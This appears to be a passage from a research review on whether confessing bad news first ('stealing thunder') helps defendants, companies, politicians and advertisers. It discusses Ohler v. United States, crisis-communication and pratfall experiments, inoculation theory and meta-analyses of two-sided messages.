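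Stanchi also suggests that a lawyer might gain some protection from a partial admission that leaves out the worst fact. In political advertising, answering one criticism made voters more resistant to other criticisms too. Stanchi adds that nobody had tested this in a legal setting. In one of the political studies, the protection weakened over three weeks, so it might not last through a long trial.

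### Ohler v. United States

In July 1997 Maria Ohler drove a van from Mexico into California, and customs inspectors found about 81 pounds (37 kilograms) of marijuana in it. Prosecutors charged her with importing the drug and possessing it with intent to distribute. They wanted the jury to hear about her 1993 felony conviction for possessing methamphetamine. Rule 609 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets prosecutors use such a conviction to attack a defendant's credibility as a witness if the judge finds that its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect. On the first day of the trial, the judge ruled that they could use the conviction if Ohler testified.

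Ohler testified that someone had taken the van to Mexico without her permission, that she had gone there to collect it, and that she knew nothing about the marijuana. Near the start of her testimony, her own lawyer asked about the 1993 conviction and she admitted it. The jury found her guilty, and the judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison. She appealed, arguing that the judge should have kept the 1993 conviction out of evidence.

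In *Ohler v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a defendant who introduces her own conviction can't complain on appeal that the judge admitted it. Rehnquist (2000), writing for the majority, explained that prosecutors normally hear the defendant testify before they decide whether to use a conviction. If her story sounds weak anyway, they may leave the conviction out, because an appeal court could overturn the verdict if the judge was wrong to admit it. Ohler took that choice away from them by disclosing the conviction first, and Rehnquist held that she could not do so and also keep her objection.

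Ohler replied that defendants who stayed silent to protect an appeal would seem to be hiding something. In the Government's brief in *Ohler v. United States*, Waxman, Robinson and colleagues doubted that jurors find defendants more credible for volunteering a conviction. They cited the 1993 mock-trial study as support for this effect and, against it, Klonoff and Colby, who could recall no trial in which a lawyer had gained by bringing out such a conviction first. They added that any gain might be undeserved, because jurors who do not know that the defendant first tried to keep the conviction out might "credit a defendant unduly for his candor."

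This objection applies to much of the usual practice, since lawyers who follow Brogdon's sequence disclose a fact only after trying to exclude it. Jurors give credit for candour because they think the defendant could have stayed silent. But once the judge has let the prosecution use the conviction, silence is unlikely to keep it hidden. Jurors who knew about the ruling might give no more credit than those in the 2003 experiment who heard the prosecutor call the disclosure a tactic.

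Justice David Souter argued in dissent that silence can mislead jurors too. If they first hear of the conviction from the prosecutor, they may conclude that the defendant meant to hide it, and blame her for deception as well as the old crime. Rule 609 is meant to warn jurors that a witness may be lying, and a defendant's own admission warns them just as well. Souter also argued that Ohler had not freely chosen to introduce the conviction, since she had opposed its use and mentioned it only to limit the damage.

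Waxman and colleagues had proposed that judges address the problem by telling jurors to infer nothing from the fact that the prosecutor raised the conviction. Rehnquist did not decide who was right about jurors. He considered hard choices part of a trial. Souter's argument is stronger on accuracy, because jurors learn of the conviction either way, and a defendant who kept quiet to protect her appeal, as the Court's rule requires, would look deceitful.

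The decision also changes the lawyer's calculation. In federal court the defendant keeps the right to appeal only if the prosecutor introduces the conviction. If that right is worth 10 points in the invented example, T rises from 40 to 50 and the threshold from 50 to 67 per cent. If the lawyer could disclose the conviction and still appeal, S would also rise, to 70, and the threshold would be 33 per cent.

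### How other courts have responded

Before 2000, federal appeal courts disagreed on whether a defendant could appeal a ruling that admitted damaging evidence after he had disclosed it himself. Garrett (2001), in a note on *Ohler v. United States*, describes some courts that allowed the appeal because a defendant was entitled to limit the damage from the judge's ruling, and others that refused because he had offered the evidence himself. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ohler* settled this for federal courts, but state courts can make their own rule.

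At Raheem Stevenson's robbery trial in Pennsylvania, the judge refused to exclude a 2005 burglary conviction, so his lawyer asked him about it at the end of his direct testimony. The jury convicted him. In 2022 a state appeal court held that a defendant could either preserve his objection for appeal or disclose the conviction himself, but "cannot do both simultaneously" (quoted in Temple Law School's *Own It or Appeal It*). The state's supreme court reversed that decision in July 2024 (Brobson, 2024).

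*For the Defense*, a journal for defence lawyers, explained in 2024 that the court distinguished Stevenson from an earlier defendant, Conner. Conner had revealed his record to look candid, and the prosecution had never used it. Stevenson had revealed his only after objecting and losing. The court also cited decisions from five states that agree with the *Ohler* majority, including Texas and Florida, and from eleven that follow the dissent, including California and Washington.

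A proposed change to Rule 609 could mean fewer federal defendants face Ohler's choice. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) released a draft for public comment that would admit a conviction not involving dishonesty against a defendant only if its value as evidence *substantially* outweighed its prejudicial effect. In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the committee recommended amendments to the rule for final approval.

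### What lawyers must disclose

Professional rules take some decisions about disclosure out of lawyers' hands. Under the 2007 version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which Stanchi cites, lawyers must tell the court about a legal authority, such as an earlier judgment, if:

- it comes from the jurisdiction whose law controls the case;
- they know that it directly contradicts their client's position;
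- the opponent has not already disclosed it.

The rules also require lawyers to disclose damaging facts in some circumstances. Otherwise, disclosure is usually a tactical choice. A lawyer may stay silent about a persuasive judgment from another state, and has some freedom to decide that a local judgment is not "directly" adverse.

In the late 1970s the Kutak Commission, which was revising the profession's code, proposed a wider duty to disclose any authority that would probably have a substantial effect on an important issue, but the narrower duty remained. Opponents said the change would turn lawyers from champions of their clients into servants of the public, and predicted that lawyers would routinely ignore it. A 1972 survey of lawyers in Washington, D.C., gave the prediction some support, as 93 per cent said they would not disclose adverse authority that the other side had failed to cite.

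Appellate lawyers, who argue mainly through written briefs, are more reluctant than trial lawyers to volunteer weaknesses. Stanchi describes a study by James Stratman that suggests this reluctance may not serve them well. Stratman studied a case in which a Pennsylvania mining company objected to depositing the money for a fine before it could appeal. He asked the lawyers to record their thoughts while writing their briefs, and court clerks to record theirs while reading them. Both sides conceded almost nothing. The clerks found the one-sided arguments unfair and eventually rejected about 70 per cent of the cases the lawyers cited as irrelevant or inapplicable.

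Stanchi warns against reading too much into Stratman's study of one case. The part of the company's brief that Stratman examined in detail attacked a lower court's decision, which clerks would treat with more respect than an opponent's argument. The company's lawyer also misrepresented that decision and never explained why the differences between this case and earlier ones should change the result. The clerks may have been reacting to these mistakes more than to the lack of concessions.

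## Does it help organisations and politicians to break their own bad news?

A trial lawyer usually knows what the opponent has found, but a company that discovers a fault in its product often can't tell whether a journalist will ever hear of it. The company also has to think about lawsuits. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), a study of companies that report their own legal violations, describes well-known friction between company lawyers and crisis managers. The usual advice in crisis management is to disclose everything quickly, but companies often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal and social consequences of what a spokesperson says.

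In 2003, Arpan and Pompper applied the idea of stealing thunder to organisations and journalists, and in 2005 Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen studied its use in corporate crises. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that audiences judge wrongdoers more kindly when they confess than when others expose them.

### A candidate who recovered almost completely

In the unpublished experiment with the most favourable political result, people were almost as willing to vote for a candidate who admitted taking part in a scandal as they would have been if there had been no scandal. Kotowski credits this finding to Ondrus and Williams in 1995. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, describe what seems to be the same experiment, in which either the politician or a newspaper revealed the scandal, but they credit it to Baldwin in 1992. Both accounts rely on the 2001 chapter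 by Williams and Dolnik, so they should probably count as one result.

A recovery that large would make confession worthwhile for most politicians. In the notation of the bank-teller example, the share of the damage that a confession repairs is (S − T) / (N − T), and confessing is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is greater than one minus that share. That threshold is 10 per cent for a confession that repairs 90 per cent of the damage, and 70 per cent for one that repairs 30 per cent. The bank-teller applicant's confessions repaired between 28 and 51 per cent of the lost credibility.

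Most later experiments on companies and politicians lack a no-disclosure control group, so they can't show how much of the damage a confession repairs.

### Explaining the confession

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on this question, six in all, on the politician and the doctor. Their pooled results include studies that had not worked well on their own. In the main experiment, the politician, Brian Wallace, had campaigned against corruption, and either he or an oversight committee revealed the prohibited donation. Participants were always told that he had returned the money, so a confession could not make him look more likely to put things right.

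In some versions of the confession, Wallace also gave his moral reasons for speaking, described how he and his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation, or did both. Students then rated him on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Who revealed the donation, and how | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Wallace, with no explanation | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
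| Wallace, with his reasons for confessing | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Wallace, with how he found the donation | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Wallace, with both explanations | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

Confessing without an explanation reliably improved ratings of his trustworthiness and expertise, but its effect on credibility could have been due to chance. Adding either explanation raised his trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale. Giving both helped no more than giving one, and in the pooled data it left trust slightly lower, so readers were probably not just impressed by a longer message.

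Across all six experiments, explaining the confession increased trustworthiness and, slightly (r = .04), credibility, but had no reliable effect on expertise. An explanation takes only a sentence or two, so it is worth including even if it added only about half as much trust as the confession itself.

It isn't clear why the explanations worked. The researchers expected Wallace to look morally thoughtful when he gave his reasons for speaking and diligent when he described the investigation. But students rated his attention to the morality of the case just as highly when he described the investigation (6.46) as when he gave his reasons (6.28). Perhaps any sign that he had taken the matter seriously would have had the same effect.

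These experiments tested only flattering explanations for confessing. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues point out that a politician might be confessing because an employee had threatened to go to the press, and that saying so would hardly help him. They also acknowledge that the offences in their stories looked fairly accidental. Readers might be less impressed by the moral reflections of someone who had set out to defraud people.

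The wrongdoer's job affected students' trust in him more than anything he said. They rated the doctor who appeared in some of the experiments as more trustworthy than the politician (r = .20), although the doctor's neglect had injured a patient.

### How much to admit

Explaining a confession adds no detail about the offence itself. Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021) studied that kind of detail in *Stealing thunder*, and they give two examples of politicians who kept their confessions vague. George W. Bush admitted to past drinking problems, presumably to soften any later news of his conviction for drink-driving. Bill Clinton admitted to causing pain in his marriage, presumably with reports of particular affairs in mind.

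In four studies, Nguyen and colleagues compared confessions with different amounts of detail. The most detailed confessions worked best, protecting both the wrongdoer's reputation for honesty and people's overall opinion of him. Vague and moderately detailed confessions did not protect overall opinion, and protected his reputation for honesty only weakly, if at all. The researchers also tested whether a bare admission would be enough for a milder offence, but they still concluded from the four studies that detail was needed.

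Wallace's confession was only moderately specific, so the small benefit from the unexplained version is roughly what we would expect from the 2021 studies. The later experiments also showed that a speaker can make up some of the difference by talking about the confession instead of the offence.

Detail may help for two reasons. If the scarcity explanation is right, a vague confession does little good because it leaves the interesting part hidden. Detail is also riskier for the speaker, since it gives journalists something to check and may lead them to other offences. An audience that believes statements made against the speaker's own interest should be more impressed by the riskier confession. But a speaker who is hiding something worse can still sound specific about the part he admits.

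People in a crisis often can't give much detail at first. In interviews that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite, crisis managers said they avoided early details because they might have to correct them later. An explanation of why the organisation is speaking is less likely to need correcting.

In 2016 the tennis player Maria Sharapova announced her failed drug test before the tennis authorities did. She gave details, explained that the rules had changed without her noticing, and said repeatedly that she felt obliged to tell the public. She lost several sponsors but won a good deal of support. Her case illustrates the tactic but cannot show whether it helped, because nobody knows how she would have fared if the authorities had spoken first.

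### Does the company's reputation matter?

Fennis and Stroebe used a measure closer to real behaviour than a rating. They gave 65 Dutch students a newspaper article about AescuMed, an invented drug company whose cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. In one version, the company disclosed the side effect at its own press conference; in the other, an outside agency revealed it. The students could then order a free CD-ROM with a health check made by the same company. When the company had disclosed the side effect itself, 59 per cent of students ordered the CD-ROM (20 of 34), compared with 13 per cent when the agency had revealed it (4 of 31).

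That difference corresponds to an r of about .47, more than three times the pooled effect on trust in the politician and doctor experiments. The sample was so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points. The stories also differed in more than who spoke. In the exposure version, an outside agency had discovered the side effect, so readers could suspect AescuMed of failing to test its medicine properly as well as of keeping quiet. Ordering a free disc is a real choice, but a much smaller one than buying the company's medicine.

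Two further experiments varied the company's record. In one, 71 students read that a real manufacturer of paints and chemicals had spilled waste into the Rhine. In the other, 74 students read that an insurer had turned down almost all its customers' claims, including valid ones. Background items on the same web page described the company as either successful and respected or troubled. A company with a poor record seemed more trustworthy when it broke the news itself, but for a company with a good record, it made no reliable difference who broke the news.

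Fennis and Stroebe offer an explanation based on the work of Eagly, Wood and Chaiken. Readers don't expect a disreputable company to volunteer bad news, so its confession surprises them and they conclude that it is honest. A respected company's reputation already protects it from the suspicion that it was hiding something. In the third experiment, an insurer that the financial regulator had warned the year before gained from confessing, but not enough to catch up with the insurer that had a good record.

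The evidence that good companies gain nothing is weaker than the evidence that bad ones gain something. Each version had only about 18 readers, too few to rule out a modest benefit. In addition, at least half of the questions in the trustworthiness score were about matters such as product quality, experience and innovation, so a reader could think a company honest and still mark it down for old-fashioned products.

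*Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad, van Laar and Hegner, 2018), a Dutch experiment with 273 people, found that after confessing, companies with a good reputation were trusted more and attracted more interest in buying than companies with a bad one. This need not contradict the previous finding, because a respected company would probably be ahead whoever broke the news. In an invented example, a respected company scores 3.1 whether it confesses or not, while a disreputable one scores 2.3 when exposed and 2.7 when it confesses. The respected company is ahead in both cases, but only the disreputable one gains by confessing.

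*Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) fits this picture less well. It found that confession worked better with people who felt strongly attached to the brand, who presumably had the best opinion of the company. Perhaps attachment works differently from a reputation that participants have just read about. Loyal customers may want a reason to forgive, and a confession gives them one. No experiment has varied both attachment and reputation, so this is a guess.

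*How to tell the crisis* also found that the effect of confession depended on the company's past, specifically its history of social responsibility. In the analysis, confession affected how serious people thought the crisis was and then how angry they felt, and these two reactions accounted for changes in their attitudes to the company, their view of its ethics and their interest in investing in it. This fits the change-of-meaning explanation, but Lee found that confession made no difference to how serious people thought the crisis was. As in the mock trials, the experiments have produced conflicting evidence about whether people reinterpret the bad news.

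### Faulty products and immoral conduct

Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, compared product-harm crises, in which a product is defective or dangerous, with moral-harm crises, in which the company has behaved unethically. The 180 Dutch participants had a better attitude towards the brand and trusted it more when the company had disclosed its unethical behaviour itself, but disclosing a product fault had no advantage over having it exposed by others.

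The kind of damage could explain this. Unethical conduct makes people doubt a company's honesty, and a confession is evidence of honesty. A dangerous product makes them doubt the company's competence, and a confession does little to restore their confidence in that. The pooled politician and doctor experiments fit this account loosely, because confession raised perceived trustworthiness more than perceived expertise.

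The headache experiment doesn't fit it at all. AescuMed's problem was a side effect of its medicine, which is plainly a product fault, but confession had a larger effect there than in any of the other experiments with published figures. The two studies are hard to compare because one counted orders for a free disc and the other asked about attitudes, trust and intention to buy. A company with a faulty product can't safely conclude from either study that confession will help or that it won't. The study by Hegner and colleagues had the larger sample, which gives some reason to expect less than AescuMed's 46-point gain.

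### Suspicion and follow-up

Audiences can come to recognise a company's confession as public relations. Lee found that confession helped only when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. The benefit also disappeared for the mock jurors who heard a prosecutor call the admission a tactic. This weakness may be more serious for companies than in court, because journalists and rivals can comment on a confession for weeks afterwards.

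Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, found the same suspicion without prompting it. They collected written views from 286 people in South Korea, some of whom distrusted all corporations and saw a company's confession as another selfish and irresponsible tactic. But in an experiment with another 426 South Koreans, people judged the company more ethical and were more willing to speak well of it when it confessed than when others exposed it. The cynics in the first study may have been a minority, or people may be more cynical about companies in general than about a particular company.

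The experiment also varied whether the company followed its announcement with good or poor action. Confessing increased the company's credibility and people's willingness to recommend it only when good action followed. In the politician and doctor experiments, corrective action made no detectable difference to trust, and confession worked about equally well with or without it. In those experiments, the corrective action was a detail in a short story, such as returning a donation. Customers waiting for a refund or a safe replacement have more reason to care what a company does next.

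Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, asked what a company needs to say about its responsibility. A company did better to add a response strategy to the objective facts if someone else had exposed the crisis, but could manage without one if it had broken the news itself. This result concerns the effect of words on reputation, so it doesn't conflict with the South Korean finding that a company has to act. It is harder to reconcile with Wallace's experience, since he gained from saying more. The difference may be that he explained why he was confessing and did not argue about who was to blame.

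Most of these experiments took place in Europe or North America. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, examined six paired cases of real crises from Western and non-Western cultures, comparing organisations that had confessed with organisations that others had exposed. They looked at what the organisations said, how messages framed the crisis and what emotions the public expressed, and concluded that the tactic may not work the same way everywhere. The public's emotions in real cases are genuine, but organisations choose whether to confess, and those that do may have milder crises or better managers. Six paired cases are too few to separate such differences from the effects of culture or confession.

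### Confessing when nobody would have found out

The usual evidence that an unforced confession earns more credit is a 2018 study by Krylova, Longacre and Phillips about a job applicant with past wrongdoing. Readers trusted an applicant who confessed and accepted responsibility when discovery was unlikely more than one who confessed but blamed others when discovery was imminent.

That comparison changes two things at once, and accepting responsibility may be enough to explain the difference. In *Should I admit my wrongdoings?*, Guchait, Guzzo and colleagues (2023) asked hospitality managers to evaluate employees who had made mistakes at work. Managers rated employees higher if they admitted a mistake first, even after the researchers controlled for how serious the mistake was. Among the employees who confessed, those who accepted responsibility were rated higher than those who blamed someone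 else. Kotowski found no effect of possible exposure, so the case for giving extra credit to an unforced confession rests more on reasoning than on data.

Managers are more suitable participants than students because they evaluate employees as part of their job. However, an employer can admire a candidate's honesty and still prefer someone with nothing to confess. The 2018 applicant gained trust but was no more likely to get the job.

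### Trust and action

The same gap between trust and action appears in other studies. Nguyen and colleagues found that even detailed confessions protected judgements of honesty somewhat better than overall opinion. In *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust*, a food brand that volunteered a drawback of one product earned more trust for another product than a brand that promoted itself. People also reported a stronger intention to buy, but that difference was no longer reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. This suggests that people can believe a seller without wanting to buy the product, although the study involved an ordinary product flaw, not a scandal.

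In the food study, the more unexpected the drawback was, the less trust the brand gained by admitting it. This also complicates the idea that surprising confessions work best. Fennis and Stroebe's disreputable companies benefited because readers were surprised by their candour, while the food brand may have suffered because readers were surprised by the fault itself and paid more attention to it.

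Companies and politicians can also deny an accusation, an option that nearly all these experiments leave out. The experiments usually compare confession with exposure by a third party whose account is fairly certain to be true. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that confession may suit a strong accusation, because the speaker would lose the dispute anyway. If the accusation comes from a doubtful source or contains obvious errors, denial may protect him better, at least until stronger evidence appears, because a confession would end doubts about his guilt that the public might otherwise have kept.

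## Do small blunders and admitted flaws make people and products more appealing?

In most experiments on convictions and scandals, speakers who confessed ended up worse off than if the fault had never come up. Some researchers who study smaller faults go further and claim that a flaw can make a person or product more appealing than having no flaw at all. The most famous evidence comes from an experiment involving a spilled cup of coffee.

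### The coffee experiment

Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966), in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, played tapes to 48 male students at the University of Minnesota. Each student heard an actor posing as a candidate for *College Bowl*, a quiz show for university teams. In some versions the actor answered 92 per cent of the difficult questions correctly and described a successful school career, and in others he answered 30 per cent correctly and described an ordinary one. On some tapes he then spilled a cup of coffee and apologised. The students rated how much they liked him.

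| | No spill | Spill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able candidate | 20.8 | 30.2 | +9.4 |
| Average candidate | 17.8 | −2.5 | −20.3 |

The key statistical test checked whether the spill affected the two candidates differently (an interaction), and it gave F = 10.33. If the spill had the same effect on both, an F that large would occur only two or three times in a thousand.

The interaction doesn't show that the able candidate gained, because a large loss for the average candidate could produce it alone. If each of the four groups had 12 students, the published figures imply a margin of error of about 13 points on each change. That puts the average candidate's true loss between 7 and 34 points, and the able candidate's true change between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 23. People usually retell the experiment as evidence that blunders make talented people more appealing, but it is stronger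 evidence that they make average people less appealing.

Aronson and his colleagues had predicted both changes. They reasoned that a very able person can seem superhuman and therefore distant, and that a blunder makes him seem less distant. A later explanation is that a blunder makes listeners pay more attention, so they notice more clearly how impressive or mediocre the person is.

The experiment measured how much students liked the candidate after an accident. Nobody asked them whether they would believe him on another subject, so it didn't test whether admitting a flaw makes someone seem more honest. His apology also revealed nothing he could have hidden, because the students had heard the cup go over.

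Popular accounts often blur this difference. A common example is John F. Kennedy, whose popularity rose after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But Kennedy also publicly took responsibility, and voters often rally behind a president in a foreign crisis, so we can't tell from his case what effect the blunder had by itself.

### Later experiments on blunders

In 1970 Robert Helmreich, Aronson and James LeFan found that the result depended on the listener's self-esteem. Students with moderate self-esteem liked an able man more after he had spilled his coffee, but those with high or low self-esteem preferred an able man who hadn't. One suggested reason is that confident people see the able man as their equal and don't enjoy watching an equal look foolish. People with low self-esteem may expect him to outshine them and want someone to look up to.

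Similarity seems to affect reactions to blunders in other ways too. In a 1968 experiment by Charles Kiesler and Gordon Goldberg, people who believed they shared many attitudes with a man thought less of him after a blunder, however able he was. This doesn't fit well with the idea that blunders make people more appealing by making them seem more like the rest of us. Kay Deaux reported in 1972 that the pratfall effect was stronger among men than among women, and the original experiment had used only men.

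Also in 1972, David Mettee and Paul Wilkins varied the seriousness of the blunder. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the man react with dismay. In the major version, the interviewer turned hostile and the man apologised profusely. The able man became reliably more likeable after the major blunder. After the minor one, listeners liked him no more than before and respected him slightly less. They liked the less able man less after either blunder, especially the major one.

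The minor version is closer to the 1966 tape, so this experiment failed to reproduce the gain from an ordinary spill. The gain in the major version may have come from listeners' sympathy for a man whose interviewer snapped at him over a cup of coffee, rather than from the blunder itself. The average man's loss did appear in both experiments.

In all these studies, the blunder was unrelated to the skill on display. Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, called such blunders peripheral and contrasted them with central ones, which involve the skill itself. For someone answering quiz questions, spilling coffee is a peripheral blunder and getting an easy question wrong is a central one. The faults that companies and defendants consider admitting are usually central, such as a drug's side effects, so the coffee experiments are a poor guide to them.

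Jones also complained that hardly anyone had tried to work out when the effect occurs. That was a little unfair to the studies of 1968 to 1972, but those were small and each varied something different. A direct repeat with a large modern sample would be more useful than another variation. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1960s*, part of a database of replication attempts, has no entry for the coffee experiment. The database covers only 11 studies from that decade, so a replication could exist elsewhere. On the published evidence, an able person can sometimes gain from a blunder, but not reliably.

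### Inoculation

Researchers have written more about deliberate admissions, and much of that work starts from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine uses a weak form of a disease to prepare the body to fight the real one. Similarly, a persuader can present a weak version of an argument against a belief and then rebut it, which prepares the audience to resist a stronger version.

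The attack makes people aware that somebody might challenge a belief they had taken for granted, which gives them a reason to defend it, and the rebuttal shows them how. The attack has to be too weak to change their minds by itself. Giving people only more reasons for the belief neither motivates them to defend it nor shows them how to answer an attack, which may be why supporting arguments alone did so little in the early experiments on toothbrushing and similar beliefs.

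A 1961 study by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared ways of defending a belief in advance. FORRT lists one successful replication of it, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

A car seller could use inoculation by telling a buyer, "Some mechanics will warn you that this model rusts, but the factory changed the steel the year before this one was built." If a mechanic later mentions rust, the buyer already has an answer. A seller who simply points out a scratch may seem honest, but he gives the buyer no answer to later criticism. The remark about rust protects the seller just as well if he invented the change of steel, at least until the buyer checks.

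### Answering the objection or leaving it

Most studies of two-sided messages compare them with one-sided messages, which give only the persuader's own case. This is a simpler test than those in inoculation research, because experimenters usually measure agreement soon after a single message, without a later attack.

Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages in a 1999 meta-analysis and reviewed the results in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Messages that raised an objection and rebutted it were more persuasive than one-sided messages (r = .08, 42 studies), while messages that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive (r = −.05, 65 studies).

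Both effects are small. By the rule of thumb for r, about 54 per cent of people who read the rebuttal version would end up above the overall midpoint, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the one-sided version. When objections go unanswered, the figures are about 47.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for the one-sided message. O'Keefe found that naming the sources of one's evidence, which requires no admission, produces about the same gain as rebuttal (r = .07).

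The two results also explain why the overall average for two-sided messages is almost exactly zero. Weighting each by its number of studies gives:

(42 × .08 + 65 × −.05) / 107 = .001

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the same studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and got an average effect of −.002. The average is close to zero because it combines messages that tend to gain a little from raising an objection with messages that tend to lose a little, and it depends on how many of each kind researchers happened to test.

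Other researchers had already found the same ranking. A 1987 meta-analysis by Sally Jackson and Mike Allen ranked messages that rebut an objection first, one-sided messages second and messages that leave objections unanswered last. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, then checked this ranking in three new experiments with 17 messages and found consistent effects across them. Using many messages matters because an experiment with only one can't separate the effect of rebutting an objection from the quality of that rebuttal. Allen's larger 1991 meta-analysis found the same order.

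O'Keefe asked whether persuaders have to choose between arguing responsibly and arguing effectively. He concluded that they don't when handling objections, since answering an objection is both more responsible and slightly more persuasive than ignoring it. However, the studies measured whether people found the answer persuasive, and a misleading answer could also persuade them. They also provide little evidence about speakers who have no good answer, though the average result suggests that these speakers would be more persuasive if they didn't mention the objection.

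### Why advertising is different

O'Keefe's 1999 analysis found that advertisers became more credible when they admitted a weakness without rebutting it. On other subjects, such as politics, doing so did not make the source more credible, and it made the message less persuasive. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising experiments also found that two-sided advertisements, which mention drawbacks as well as strengths, made the source more credible.

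The usual explanation is that people expect an advertisement to mention only good points, because the advertiser wants their money. When it mentions a bad one, they look for a reason other than money and may decide that the advertiser is honest. Kelley called this reasoning augmentation. Someone arguing about a public issue gets less credit, because audiences often expect a fair speaker to mention the other side anyway. Mentioning it then gives them a reason to disagree without making the speaker more credible.

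This explanation fits the pattern but isn't proven by it, because advertisements also tend to concern matters people care less about and to admit only trivial flaws. *Understanding two‐sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007) compares several theories of how two-sided messages persuade, and reasoning about the advertiser's motives is only one of them.

More credibility doesn't necessarily bring more sales. Some advertising experiments have found that two-sided messages raise credibility but lower people's intention to buy, while others have found that intentions rise. Trust in the food brand that admitted a drawback rose, but the gain in buying intentions was not reliable. These intentions are also only questionnaire answers, which may not match what people actually buy.

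A simple model shows why trust and sales can part company. Suppose a buyer believes each claim in an ordinary advertisement with probability b. The advertiser gives up one claim by admitting a flaw, and this raises the buyer's belief in the remaining claims by d. If the remaining claims would be worth V to the buyer if true, and the abandoned one would be worth v, the admission makes the product more attractive when:

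d × V > b × v

Suppose, for illustration, that b is .6, d is .1 and V is 30. The gain on the left is 3, so the advertiser benefits from the admission only if the abandoned claim was worth less than 5. An advertiser can therefore benefit from admitting that a camera comes in one colour, but not that its pictures are blurred, even if both admissions make buyers equally trusting. A very trivial flaw would probably increase trust less than a serious one, but the model explains why advertisers prefer to admit small faults. It has no term for faults the advertiser doesn't disclose, because buyers can't take into account a fault they don't know about.

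The published averages for advertising may also be too high. O'Keefe and Hoeken left Eisend's 2006 analysis out of their review because it counted several results from the same participants separately. Treating 100 people who answer three questions as 300 people can make an average look more certain than it is. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) re-examined meta-analyses of advertising in general and, after correcting for bias, found a lower estimate of its effectiveness. They didn't study admissions in particular, but there is no obvious reason why research on admissions would be free of the same bias.

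### A minor flaw after the good points

One group of experiments did measure purchases. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, proposed that a minor flaw can make a product more attractive, but only if the buyer is putting little effort into the decision and hears about the flaw after hearing something good.

One explanation starts from the finding that people who aren't thinking hard tend to form an opinion early and stick to it. A minor flaw then makes them look back at what they liked, and because the flaw is too weak to change their minds, they end up thinking even better of the good points. People who are paying attention wait until they have heard everything, so they count the flaw against the product.

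In the purchase experiment, an experimenter offered 235 students chocolate bars on a university campus on a hot day. The experimenter described the bars as chilled, a favourite in taste tests and about half the normal price. Some students were also told that the bar was a bit broken and shown it in its transparent wrapper. Some of the students were about to sit an exam, and the researchers expected them to be too preoccupied to think much about chocolate. The others were walking around.

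Ein-Gar and colleagues ran two further experiments online. In one, 141 people read about hiking boots, and the flaw was that they came in only two colours. The researchers distracted some of these readers by asking them to count how often they looked away from the screen. In the other, 83 people read about champagne glasses with an elegant design, and some also learned that the glasses didn't come in a hard box. The researchers used a questionnaire to sort these readers by whether they usually think quickly and intuitively or carefully and analytically.

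| | Little thought, no flaw | Little thought, flaw | Careful thought, no flaw | Careful thought, flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate: bars bought per student | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Boots: interest in buying (1 to 7) | 3.29 | 4.26 | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Glasses: willingness to try (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.83 | 3.94 | 2.83 |

The preoccupied students bought about twice as many bars when the chocolate was broken, while the other students bought a little over half as many as when it was intact. The experiments with boots and glasses found the same reversal. Mentioning the flaw had no reliable overall effect in any of the three experiments, because the gain in one group offset the loss in the other. For the chocolate, the average of the two groups was 0.33 bars with the flaw and 0.32 without it. A seller who couldn't tell how carefully customers were thinking would therefore have gained almost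 nothing by mentioning the flaw.

The table also shows that the flaw only brought distracted buyers up to about the level of careful buyers who heard only good points. Interest in the boots, for example, was 4.26 among the distracted buyers and 4.24 among the careful ones.

Buyers might have thought the bar was cheap because it was broken. Ein-Gar and colleagues rejected this explanation because making that connection takes thought, and the flaw put off the students who were thinking more carefully. Their argument is reasonable, but "bit broken, half price" is a familiar offer that takes little thought to understand. Students waiting for an exam may also differ from students out for a walk in more than attention. For example, they might be hungrier and less fussy about how the chocolate looks.

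A fourth experiment tested whether the order of the information mattered. All 136 participants read about hiking boots with seven good features and saw a picture of them beside a damaged shoebox, either before or after the description. On a scale from −3 to 3, distracted readers rated the boots 2.17 when the damaged box came last and 1.45 when it came first. They also rated the boots' good features more highly when the box came last. Attentive readers rated the boots almost the same in either order (1.87 and 1.88).

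This supports the idea that timing matters, but nobody in the experiment saw an undamaged box, so the result could mean that a flaw at the end helps, or only that a flaw at the beginning hurts. The distraction was also not very strong. Readers who had to count their glances reported putting in somewhat less effort than the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

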